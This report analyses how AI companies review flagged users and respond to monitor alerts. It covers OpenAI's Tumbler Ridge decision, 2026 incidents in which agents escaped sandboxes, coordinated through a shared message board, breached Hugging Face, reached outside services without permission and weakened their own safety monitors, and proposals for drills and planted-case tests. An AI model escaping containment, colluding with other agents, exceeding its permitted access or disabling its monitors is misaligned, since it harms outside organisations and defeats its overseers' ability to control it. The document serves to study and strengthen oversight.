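In November, OpenAI also asked the judge to throw out all 41 suits. It argued that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, and that it had no duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT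 is a licensed psychotherapist.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the chat material secret, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed OpenAI to black out weapon-making instructions and one person's name, and ordered the rest of the complaints made public by 8 December. The parties must still agree on what to remove from the full logs. A hearing on moving the cases is set for 17 December. In Canada, OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

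The conversations should show what the reviewers read, but only internal records can show why the company rejected a recommendation. If the judge accepts that OpenAI had no duty to warn, the cases could end before any court examines those records.

### Were the reviewers right?

Hindsight partly explains why it seems that the reviewers recognised a killer and the routine silenced them. According to Mint, OpenAI also decided not to report a Texas teenager who had ChatGPT act out a shooting at his school and who uploaded a map of the building and photos of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by him since. His file sounds at least as alarming as what is public about Van Rootselaar's. If he had attacked his school and she had not, people would now be asking why OpenAI had not reported him.

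Judging how well OpenAI's investigators decided would require knowing how many other users they wanted to report and what those users went on to do, because an investigator who recommends calling the police in every worrying case will be right about every attacker whose case she reviews. The staff also don't seem to have been unanimous, since only some of the dozen or so who discussed the account reportedly urged calling the police.

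The number of similar accounts matters for the decision too. Suppose that a share p of users with files like hers would go on to attack, that a call to the police would stop an attack with probability e, and that an attack does H times as much harm as a mistaken referral. Calling does more good than harm if

p × e × H > 1 − p

Suppose reporting a user would prevent an attack half the time, and an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken report. Reporting is then worthwhile if more than about one user in 500 would attack. If there were 50 accounts like hers and one belonged to an attacker, OpenAI should have reported all 50. If there were 5,000 and still only one attacker, reporting them all would have done more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about how much worse an attack is than a mistaken report, but no one can judge the decision without some estimate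 of how common such accounts are. As the first section explained, real threats are rare even among flagged conversations.

A mistaken referral can do real harm. OpenAI points out that it can distress a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. Some users might also stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have urged them to get help, or switch to one that nobody monitors.

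The police can combine a referral with information that a chatbot company lacks. Van Rootselaar, for example, had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. OpenAI's reviewers could have judged her conversations correctly and still underestimated the danger. This is a reason to refer some cases before the conversations alone prove that a threat is credible. British Columbia's claim that one call could have prevented the attack goes much further, because nobody knows what the RCMP would have found or been able to do eight months earlier.

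There is better evidence that the referral threshold was too high than that the reviewers were unusually perceptive. OpenAI already knew about the killings when it said that it would refer the account today, so hindsight may have influenced that judgment. But if the timing given in the letter is right, the company had loosened the criteria before the attack, on the advice of outside experts.

### A bad threshold or a bad decision

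Even so, OpenAI has an interest in blaming a rule that it has already replaced. The old rule might have been reasonable, with someone applying it badly or for the wrong reasons. The two explanations predict different things:

| Evidence | If the threshold was bad | If the decision was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts apply the June 2025 criteria to the file | Most say it falls short | Most say it qualifies |
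| Reasons recorded at the time | No stated target, weapon or date | Publicity, or another reason outside the criteria |
| Cases OpenAI referred that summer | They met the criteria more clearly | Some were no more alarming than hers |
| Other users who fell short of the criteria | Several went on to commit violence | Very few did |

The experts shouldn't know which user became a killer, so her file would have to be mixed with others from the same months, including the Texas teenager's. Her conversations could usefully be compared with those of a Tennessee student whom OpenAI did report because he appeared to be planning a school shooting. If he named a place and a date and she didn't, that would suggest the reporting threshold explains why OpenAI reported only him. If their conversations were much alike, OpenAI would have to explain why it called the police about him and not her.

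Both explanations could be true. A vague threshold leaves more room for a manager's preferences, and "credible and imminent" is vague enough for two careful people to disagree about the same conversation. The threshold and the decision may also both have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew in June 2025. Ruling that out would require knowing what happened after every account ban for violence around that time, including those of users the company never reported.

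## What happened when alerts about AI agents reached staff?

In 2026, OpenAI's monitors repeatedly alerted staff to AI agents that had got round their restrictions. On 27 June and 20 September, staff looked into an alert promptly, but the agents kept running. Deciding whether to pause them should have been easier than the decision about Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, because pausing a test loses a company some time and computing power but doesn't send the police to someone's home.

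All of these cases happened during OpenAI's own tests, training runs and internal work, and the tests ran without many of the safeguards in the versions customers use. The cases are therefore better evidence of how staff respond to alerts than of how often ChatGPT misbehaves.

### Before the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and looking for the answers. OpenAI had put each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. They got out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and also used it as a message board. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research.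 It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them later took part in the attack.

Staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and matches each sign to the steps in the first section.

| Date | What staff learned | What happened next | Where the signal was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
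| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the board | Between the team and the people with power to act |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop | Decide |
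| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of Artifactory | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, and took the service offline. Tests resumed on 7 July | Judge |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Detect |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests | Not lost, but the breach was a week old |

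OpenAI's accounts don't show whether the team that noticed the problem in May reported it and got no response, or didn't realise it was important. A clearer escalation path would help in the first case, while the second requires people who can recognise a dangerous agent.

The June alert is the most instructive because the on-call responders (staff who must answer alerts during a set period) diagnosed much of the problem correctly but still advised against stopping. The alert came the day after agents had taken control of Artifactory. The responders linked it to the correct test and worked out that agents were using the service both to leave messages and to reach other parts of the network.

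OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. Perhaps agents scanning a network during a hacking test seemed to be doing their job. The responders also seem to have missed the administrator accounts that agents had created the day before, since OpenAI reports finding an unauthorised account only on 5 July.

As with police referrals, weighing the harms suggests that even a small chance of escape should have been enough to stop testing. If an escape would do 1,000 times as much damage as losing a day of testing, a one-day pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of escape is above 0.1%. The responders already knew that agents had found a forbidden route through the network, so they could hardly have put the chance below 0.1%.

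That reasoning benefits from hindsight, and it matters how many similar alerts the same staff had dealt with, which OpenAI hasn't published. If hacking tests set off dozens of these alerts a week, stopping for each would have made testing impossible, and the staff may have come to see them as normal, as NASA's engineers did with damaged seals.

On 5 July, the responders treated the problem as a break-in to one service and dealt with that thoroughly. They withdrew the credentials that agents had been sharing, blocked the route the agents had used and told the maker of Artifactory about the flaw. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible didn't know that the board existed or understand what it meant for supposedly isolated agents to be communicating. On-call staff had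 found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. The company already had the information, so better monitoring wouldn't have prevented this. A routine that required someone to check earlier alerts about the same service before approving a restart might have.

OpenAI then learned of its own role partly by luck. Agents triggered the alert on 19 July by attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and that attack was unrelated to how they got into Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have continued to think it was a possible victim. Hugging Face might have made the connection instead, because its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

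After staff decided to stop the work, they took several days to shut it all down. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The agents had meanwhile read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. These included credentials for the security monitoring tool that had produced the June and July alerts.

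OpenAI published two accounts on the same day and accepted more blame in the shorter one, a summary. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary that they "should have". In the summary, it also conceded that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident.

### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI's new procedure relies on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, along with the actions it takes. Before the breach, the company used such monitors on much of its training and internal coding, but not on the tests in which the agents escaped. The procedure now works like this:

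1. The monitor picks out activity that looks deceptive, destructive or outside the agent's permissions.
2. The system notifies security and research staff. The goal is to do this within 30 minutes.
3. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour of the day or night, and whoever answers may end the run.
4. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

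The last step is a default stop rule, under which a severe alert stops the test unless responders can show that the alert is false. In June, responders apparently asked whether the activity was bad enough to justify stopping the test. Their investigation confirmed that the alert was real, so the new rule would have required them to stop, but only if someone had rated the alert as severe. A network scan during a hacking test might not have received that rating.

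A rule like this will also stop some harmless work. Suppose a company gets 20 severe alerts a month, 18 of them false, and staff can clear two thirds of the false ones in time. The rule then pauses eight runs a month, six of them harmless. That seems acceptable if it catches the other two, but researchers who keep losing work will want staff to clear alerts faster, and a hurried responder may decide an alert is false because most are. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some correct flags even without a deadline.

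Agents can also do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July, agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38, and at 05:04, 26 minutes later, they posted working credentials where other agents could use them. A responder paged at 04:38 could have followed the half-hour rule and still been too late to prevent the posting. OpenAI is building software to end a test if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

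OpenAI says, based on its own review of the records, that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. For that review, the company had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and monitors adjusted this way usually do better on the old incident than on the next one.

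Earlier detection also wouldn't have been enough. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and nobody stopped the tests. An extra page on 10 July would have helped only if staff had responded to it differently than they did to the June alert.

### Two and a half hours in September

The procedure soon faced a real case. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have been offline found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its security upgrades in August, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's report on the incident, gives the times:

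| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent gets a reply from outside |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises an alert at P0, the highest severity |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert |
| 10:32 | The 30 minutes allowed by the August rule run out, counting from the alert |
| 12:34 | The run ends |

(The 10:32 entry is a calculation from the rule and doesn't come from OpenAI's timeline.)

Detection worked well and took the monitor 12 minutes, which other outlets round to 15. A person responded three minutes later, but the run then continued for about two and a half hours.

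The default stop rule appears to have applied. P0 is the only level that pages the security team immediately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), and the alert was true, so nobody could have shown it to be false. Staff should therefore have paused the run by 10:32, and they missed that deadline by two hours. Neither Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) nor TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions whether anyone invoked the rule.

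According to Business Standard, OpenAI attributed the delay to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all, because it should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff may have assumed that the software would already have ended the run if the activity were serious enough. If so, adding an automatic stop made staff less reliable at stopping runs themselves, much as having a second nurse can make the first less careful.

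The backup OpenAI was planning in August wouldn't have helped either, because it would end a test only when nobody answered the page, and here somebody answered within three minutes. Acknowledging an alert shows only that a person has seen it. A timer would have covered this case, provided it worked, by stopping the run at 10:32 unless someone had recorded a reason for calling the alert false.

OpenAI's safety case for the training run (its argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead) assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. In the passage that Business Standard quotes, OpenAI lists no assumption about how quickly anyone would act after detection.

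The direct harm was small. The agent sent 18 more questions to the chatbot after its first successful one and never completed its task, and OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. The company still ended that training run permanently. It also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested its systems further. OpenAI has since added two independent network blocks, either of which would have prevented the escape. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, it is also revising its procedures for intervening.

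When OpenAI looked for similar cases, it found agents that had reached outside services by the same route without setting off an alert of the expected severity. Staff or software had also misread some alerts. If an agent hadn't obtained the information it was searching for, they took this as a sign that it hadn't reached outside services, although its requests had.

Grading alerts by their results may be a wider habit. In one of the misses that OpenAI graded as low severity when it tested the new safeguards on its long-running model, an agent explored other machines belonging to the employee it was working for and tried, without success, to get into other employees' machines. The failed attempt did no damage, but it is a useful warning of what the agent might do if it got in. Whether the 30-minute rule applies also depends on the severity grade, so an alert graded too low can miss the whole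 procedure.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that on 3 and 6 October, agents doing internal coding jobs made changes that weakened the alerts meant for staff. Help Net Security adds that neither case received the P0 rating or stopped automatically.

By OpenAI's dates, the alerts of 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. If alerts were spread evenly over the week, the chance of all four falling on a weekend would be about 1 in 150. But a pattern noticed afterwards in four cases is weak evidence, and OpenAI doesn't attribute any of the delays to weekend staffing. Even so, agents run through weekends, so the most senior person on duty then needs the authority to stop a run and the confidence to use it.

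### The Australian Medicare portal

In another case, no alert reached staff. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened some files that weren't public. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal information and that the portal doesn't handle individual medical records or payments.

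OpenAI discovered the access 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, on 10 September, according to Mediafax. California allows developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, though access to a statistics portal is unlikely to count as one. In July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the same day it found evidence of a link.

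Some delay is understandable when a company has to search enormous logs to work out what an agent did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents. He said it was trying to balance openness against the need to understand the records and work with the affected organisations. OpenAI has notified dozens of these organisations and expects its review to take months.

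However, the Australian government could have examined its own logs and closed the gap without waiting for a full explanation. Telling an affected organisation privately is also much easier than publishing an account. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, from the technology site TechRadar, reports that in another case a model had used a wiki as a message board for agents, and that OpenAI kept this quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI is now working on rules for disclosing such incidents.

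Neither the affected parties nor the company's own monitors can be the only safeguard. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, the same weekend as the escape from the training run. OpenAI hadn't answered questions about this when he wrote. If Transluce is right, staff dealing with a top-severity alert that Sunday may have been working on the less serious of two problems.

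### How Anthropic found its incidents

Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, and Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Anthropic's failure came at a different step from OpenAI's:

| | From the start of the activity to the first sign noticed by staff | From that sign to the halt |
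|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before the Hugging Face breach | About two weeks | About eight weeks, with a short break in early July |
| OpenAI, 20 September | 12 minutes | About two and a half hours |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests | About three months | Less than a day |

As far as Anthropic's published account shows, no warning about these tests reached its staff. The company found the incidents only when it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure.

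Anthropic deserves credit for halting its tests quickly, but its decision was easier than the one OpenAI's responders faced. When Anthropic stopped its tests on 23 July, everyone in the industry knew that agents could escape from a hacking test and attack a real company. OpenAI's responders had to interpret an ambiguous network scan in June without that example. A fairer comparison would be how Anthropic's staff handle an unclear alert on a weekend, but the company hasn't published such a case.

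Anthropic's new software for tests stops the agent before alerting anyone, while OpenAI's August procedure alerts a person and expects that person to stop the run. If the person alerted is confused or absent, the agent stays stopped under Anthropic's arrangement but keeps running under OpenAI's. Stopping the agent first depends on the software working, as OpenAI found on 20 September. It also interrupts harmless tests when the detector is wrong, though the loss is usually small.

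### What this means for public products

OpenAI argues that its public products are much safer than the agents in the Hugging Face tests. When it reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some tests. OpenAI also used records of the incident to test auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined. These are preliminary results from the company's own experiments, but removing safeguards very likely makes some difference.

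The internal cases are more informative about what happens after an alert, and here many customers are in a weaker position than OpenAI. Businesses can build their own agents on OpenAI's models by sending requests through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. In its documentation for developers, OpenAI sets out which of these requests its misalignment monitoring covers:

| Type of request | Monitored | Can be stopped automatically |
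|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with features that let OpenAI recognise a continuing conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without those features | Yes, and the customer can set up alerts | No |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

A customer in the middle row can receive an alert about its agent but must handle the response itself. It needs someone on duty who can recognise that the alert is real and has the authority to stop the agent. OpenAI's specialists struggled with these steps on their own systems, and a retailer with an agent that emails customers may have nobody assigned to respond. OpenAI warns developers that the monitoring can miss problems and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions.

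### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's response

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises an essay in *The Atlantic* by David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency and left after more than three years. Robinson argues that the company's safety culture is broken. He thinks OpenAI reacts to problems after they emerge, which guarantees failures, and cites the Hugging Face breach and the automatic stop that didn't work. He wants AI companies to learn from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, which build in enough redundancy that a single mistake or broken part doesn't cause a disaster. He also says that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company moved so fast that this was next to impossible.

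In August, before he wrote, OpenAI had said that the incident should never have occurred and had promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It had also paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work, which it said had delayed its research at significant cost. A company that cared only about speed would not have done this, though OpenAI acted after the breach had become public.

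The sequence of events partly supports Robinson. OpenAI extended its monitoring to tests after agents escaped from one, and closed the network gap after an agent used it. But people in aviation also learned much of what they know from crashes, including the one that led to the industry's confidential reporting system. Learning from failures is a weakness only if each lesson applies only to the fault that prompted it.

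By that standard, OpenAI did better on detection than on stopping. After July, it required monitoring for all training and testing in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. This probably explains why staff heard about the September agent within minutes, even though it escaped by a new route from a different kind of task. The rule for stopping was also broad enough to cover the new case, but it was mainly an expectation about what people would do, and on 20 September the people on duty were unsure whether to follow it.

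## How can a review function be tested?

On 20 September 2026, an agent escaped at OpenAI and staff hesitated to stop the run. An unannounced drill could have exposed this weakness without an escape. Before anything goes wrong, a company can test its reviewers, its escalation path and its ability to stop a system. It should test each one separately, because a company with excellent reviewers may still take hours to halt an agent.

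| Test of | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Plant known problems among her ordinary cases | Share of planted problems she misses |
| The escalation path | Raise a realistic alert without warning | Time from the alert to a decision |
| The power to stop | Have the person on duty halt a real system | Time from the decision to the system's last action |

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call for "explicit tests of reviewing power" to replace the bare claim that a human is in the loop. They describe oversight as fictional when a reviewer lacks the practical means to judge independently, such as time, evidence or authority. They suggest measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override the system or escalate, and how many planted errors they catch. The last measure is the hardest to fake, since a reviewer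 can raise her average time by leaving a case open. Kasneci and Kasneci call their measures illustrative and report no trial of them.

### Planting known problems

A seeded test case is a known problem that someone secretly places in a reviewer's queue. In the running example, it might be an invented conversation in which a user asks which of his former colleagues work late. The company knows the right answer, so it can calculate a miss rate, which it can almost never do from ordinary work. Some planted cases should be harmless, such as a conversation with a novelist researching a murder, because otherwise a reviewer who escalated everything would get a perfect score.

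Override rates can't replace tests with planted cases, because they don't show whether the reviewer was right to overrule the system. The correct decision on a planted case is known in advance, so testers can check the reviewer's decision against it.

Once the reviewer has given her verdict, the software has to reveal that the case was planted, or someone might call the police about a user who doesn't exist. Planting also makes dangerous cases more common, so reviewers may catch a larger share of them than they normally would, because of the low-prevalence effect. The distortion is small if 8% of flags are already real, but large for someone reading unflagged conversations, where real cases are far rarer.

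### What 60 correct answers prove

Suppose a reviewer gets 60 dangerous planted cases and misses none. If her true miss rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 4.9%, so a reviewer who misses nearly one dangerous case in 20 could still get a perfect score.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If someone makes no errors in n cases, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. The shortcut is slightly too pessimistic for small samples, so the table gives exact figures:

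| Planted cases, with none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Most reviewers will miss some cases, which makes their true miss rate less certain. If a reviewer misses 12 of 60, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. A company therefore can't rank two fairly good reviewers by testing them on 60 cases each. It could pool the results of 13 reviewers, which would give it 780 cases and a precise figure for the team, but one very poor reviewer could go unnoticed in the average.

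These limits also apply only to the kinds of problem the company planted. A reviewer who catches 300 threats written in English may still miss one in Dutch.

### When two reviewers disagree

A company can also give two reviewers the same real cases, without telling them, and compare their verdicts. This doesn't require knowing the right answer. Simple percentage agreement is misleading, though, because two people who dismiss nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

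kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 flagged conversations:

| | Second reviewer escalates | Second reviewer dismisses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer escalates** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **First reviewer dismisses** | 6 | 84 | 90 |
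| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 88 of the 100 conversations. Since each dismisses 90%, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is poor. At least one reviewer escalates 16 of the conversations, but both escalate only four of those.

A low kappa may mean that one reviewer is bad at the job or that the criteria are vague. OpenAI could have tested its phrase "credible and imminent" by having several reviewers apply it separately to the same files. A high kappa is less informative, because two reviewers who rely on the same misleading summary will make the same mistakes.

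### Fictional bombs in real bags

Airports have planted test cases for decades. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether she has found a fictional item. If she has, she examines the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold.

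In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to find out how many images it takes to measure one person's skill. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck.

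About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, as long as the images were hard enough. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, and that took 214 images on average. A standard formula predicts how reliability (r) changes when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

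Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises it to 0.82 (1.4 / 1.7). The formula matched the airport's results well.

A reviewer at an AI company who reads 84 flags a day, 3% of them planted, would see about two and a half planted cases a day. She would need around 85 working days, or four months, to get through 214. The right number for conversations could be quite different, since conversations may vary more in difficulty than X-ray images do.

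Buser and colleagues also compared these scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests, so the images do measure an ability that screeners use to find real items. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones. A company that tests reviewers only with planted cases should expect them to do worse on real ones.

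### Familiar tests and new threats

Screeners' scores on the projected images rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, and Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of every object, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. The average screener saw 345 projected images every six months, so someone who stayed all four years would have seen each object roughly four or five times.

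Screeners can also recognise a test image because it looks artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues describe, screeners thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. An invented conversation may be equally easy to spot if the fictional user never makes a typing error or changes the subject. People can also learn what test cases usually look like without recognising a particular one. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets mainly helped people find similar targets, so practice on bomb threats may not help a reviewer much in spotting subtler dangers.

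A company can measure this problem by adding new cases every month and scoring them separately. If reviewers catch 95% of the reused cases and 60% of the new ones, the 60% is a better estimate of how well they will handle an unfamiliar threat. Good new cases include conversations that the monitor failed to flag and altered versions of real incidents.

Immediate feedback at airports creates another danger. A screener who mostly sees threats as fictional images may assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contained no test item. Buser and colleagues therefore think airports should keep running covert tests as well. An AI company could avoid the problem by waiting until the end of the week to tell reviewers which cases were planted, provided the software stops those cases from going any further in the meantime.

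### Undercover tests at US airports

In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. ABC's sources were officials who had heard the results. Government officials then confirmed the figure to CNN, according to WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015).

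Seventy tests is a small sample, but even allowing for chance, the failure rate in tests like these would be at least 88%.

That figure is not the screeners' miss rate, because the undercover teams were also testing the equipment and the procedures, as *Aviation Security* (2016) points out. The report is by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In one test that ABC described, a metal detector correctly went off, but the search that followed missed a fake bomb taped to the agent's back. After later tests at eight airports, the department's inspector general blamed technology, human error and procedures, and said that his team had "found layers of security simply missing", according to The Washington Times (2015).

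The US tests therefore showed that the whole system could fail, but not how much the results would have improved with better screeners. An AI company that runs only end-to-end tests would have the same difficulty, so it also needs to test each part separately.

The US government retrained almost all its screeners after the 2015 tests. In 2017, undercover teams still got through about 80% of the time, according to an unnamed source quoted in International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. A later GAO report confirms that the 2017 tests found deficiencies in screeners' performance but doesn't confirm the percentage. The two sets of tests may also have differed in difficulty, so the drop from 96% in 2015 to 80% in 2017 is weak evidence that the retraining helped.

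### Who runs the test

Screeners also took about 6,500 routine covert tests a year, organised by local airport staff. In 2015, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the screeners, hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests than on those organised by local staff.

The most likely reason is that screeners had recognised the local testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers the screeners didn't know. Some used new employees or borrowed staff from other government agencies. The gap shrank after TSA told local managers about the contractor's results, which suggests that an occasional outside test can keep an internal one accurate.

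A team leader at an AI company who writes all the planted cases has a similar problem, because her reviewers will learn her style. She also benefits if they do well. Someone outside the team should write and place at least some of the cases.

Someone should also check that the tests are still running. Nearly 14% of US airports submitted no results from projected-image tests in 2013. At some airports, the software didn't work with new X-ray machines, so staff had switched it off for long periods. TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. Anthropic had a similar gap when its biology safeguards were off for outside workers and nobody questioned the lack of flags.

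### Drills for the escalation path

A planted case tests whether a reviewer would escalate. A drill tests what happens next. The company creates a realistic sign of danger, such as a harmless program that behaves like an agent scanning a forbidden network, and warns only the few people who run the drill. It then records the time at which:

1. the forbidden activity starts
2. the monitor raises an alert
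3. someone acknowledges the alert
4. someone judges it to be genuine
5. someone orders a halt
6. the activity stops.

A single figure for the whole sequence would not show which step is weak. In OpenAI's September case, nearly all the delay came after someone had acknowledged the alert.

Drills should include the conditions in which people are most likely to fail. The company could secretly tell the first person on the rota not to answer, to see whether the alert reaches a deputy. Another drill could take place late on a Saturday, or use an alert that the software has graded as less severe than it is. The company could also make an automatic stop fail silently, as happened in September, to see whether staff notice that the agent is still running.

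At least one drill should depend on a junior employee stopping a run, because written authority to do so is of little use to someone who expects to get into trouble for using it. The company should look at whether she asks for permission first, whether a senior colleague reverses her decision, and how her manager treats her if the alert turns out to be false.

Staff who know about drills may dismiss a real alert as another exercise. The company can reduce this risk by ending a drill only after the activity has stopped, so that staff have to act even if they think it's a drill. Each drill interrupts real work, so most companies will run only a few a year. Even if staff stop the activity in time in ten out of ten drills, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%. Drills are therefore better for finding faults than for proving that a process is reliable.

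Kasneci and Kasneci propose a broader version called fault injection, in which a company plants a controlled fault in a realistic workflow and observes whether the organisation detects, contains and recovers from it.

### Does the stop button work?

Giving an order to stop doesn't always stop everything, as OpenAI found when it shut down the agents behind the Hugging Face breach.

To test a review function, the person on duty should halt a real system using her own account, since her permissions may have lapsed or may never have covered that system. Someone should then check for anything still active, such as agents the system had started, scheduled jobs or working passwords.

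Staff should also be able to turn off part of a public product, such as a single feature or one customer's agent. If they can only shut down a whole chatbot with millions of users, they will wait for more proof than they should before acting on one alert. The company should test the restart too, by checking whether the person who approves it has seen the earlier alerts about the same system.

### Records for an outsider

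An outsider can judge a past decision only if the company kept the right records. The most important are:

- the case as the reviewer saw it, including what the software hid or summarised
- the monitor's score and the version of the criteria in force that day
- each person's judgment and reasons, written down before she saw anyone else's
- the time of each step from the alert to the halt
- who had the authority to decide, who actually decided, and any recommendation that person rejected
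- earlier alerts about the same user or system
- evidence that the ban or shutdown worked.

Such records would resolve most of the disputed questions about Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. The company should store them where neither the reviewers nor an AI agent can alter them.

These records describe single cases, but an outsider also needs to know how the company is supposed to oversee its systems. Gaube and colleagues offer a useful framework for this, with three layers of oversight. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, real-time oversight is a radiologist correcting one patient's report. Systemic oversight is a developer watching thousands of results for signs that the software is getting worse. Compliance oversight is an official using patients' reports to order changes. The framework includes a template on which an organisation records who does each job, what information and authority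 they have, and how their tools might fail.

Seeded cases mainly test the first layer. A company could test the second by submitting a batch of decisions with a planted bias, where each decision looks reasonable alone, and checking whether anyone notices the pattern.

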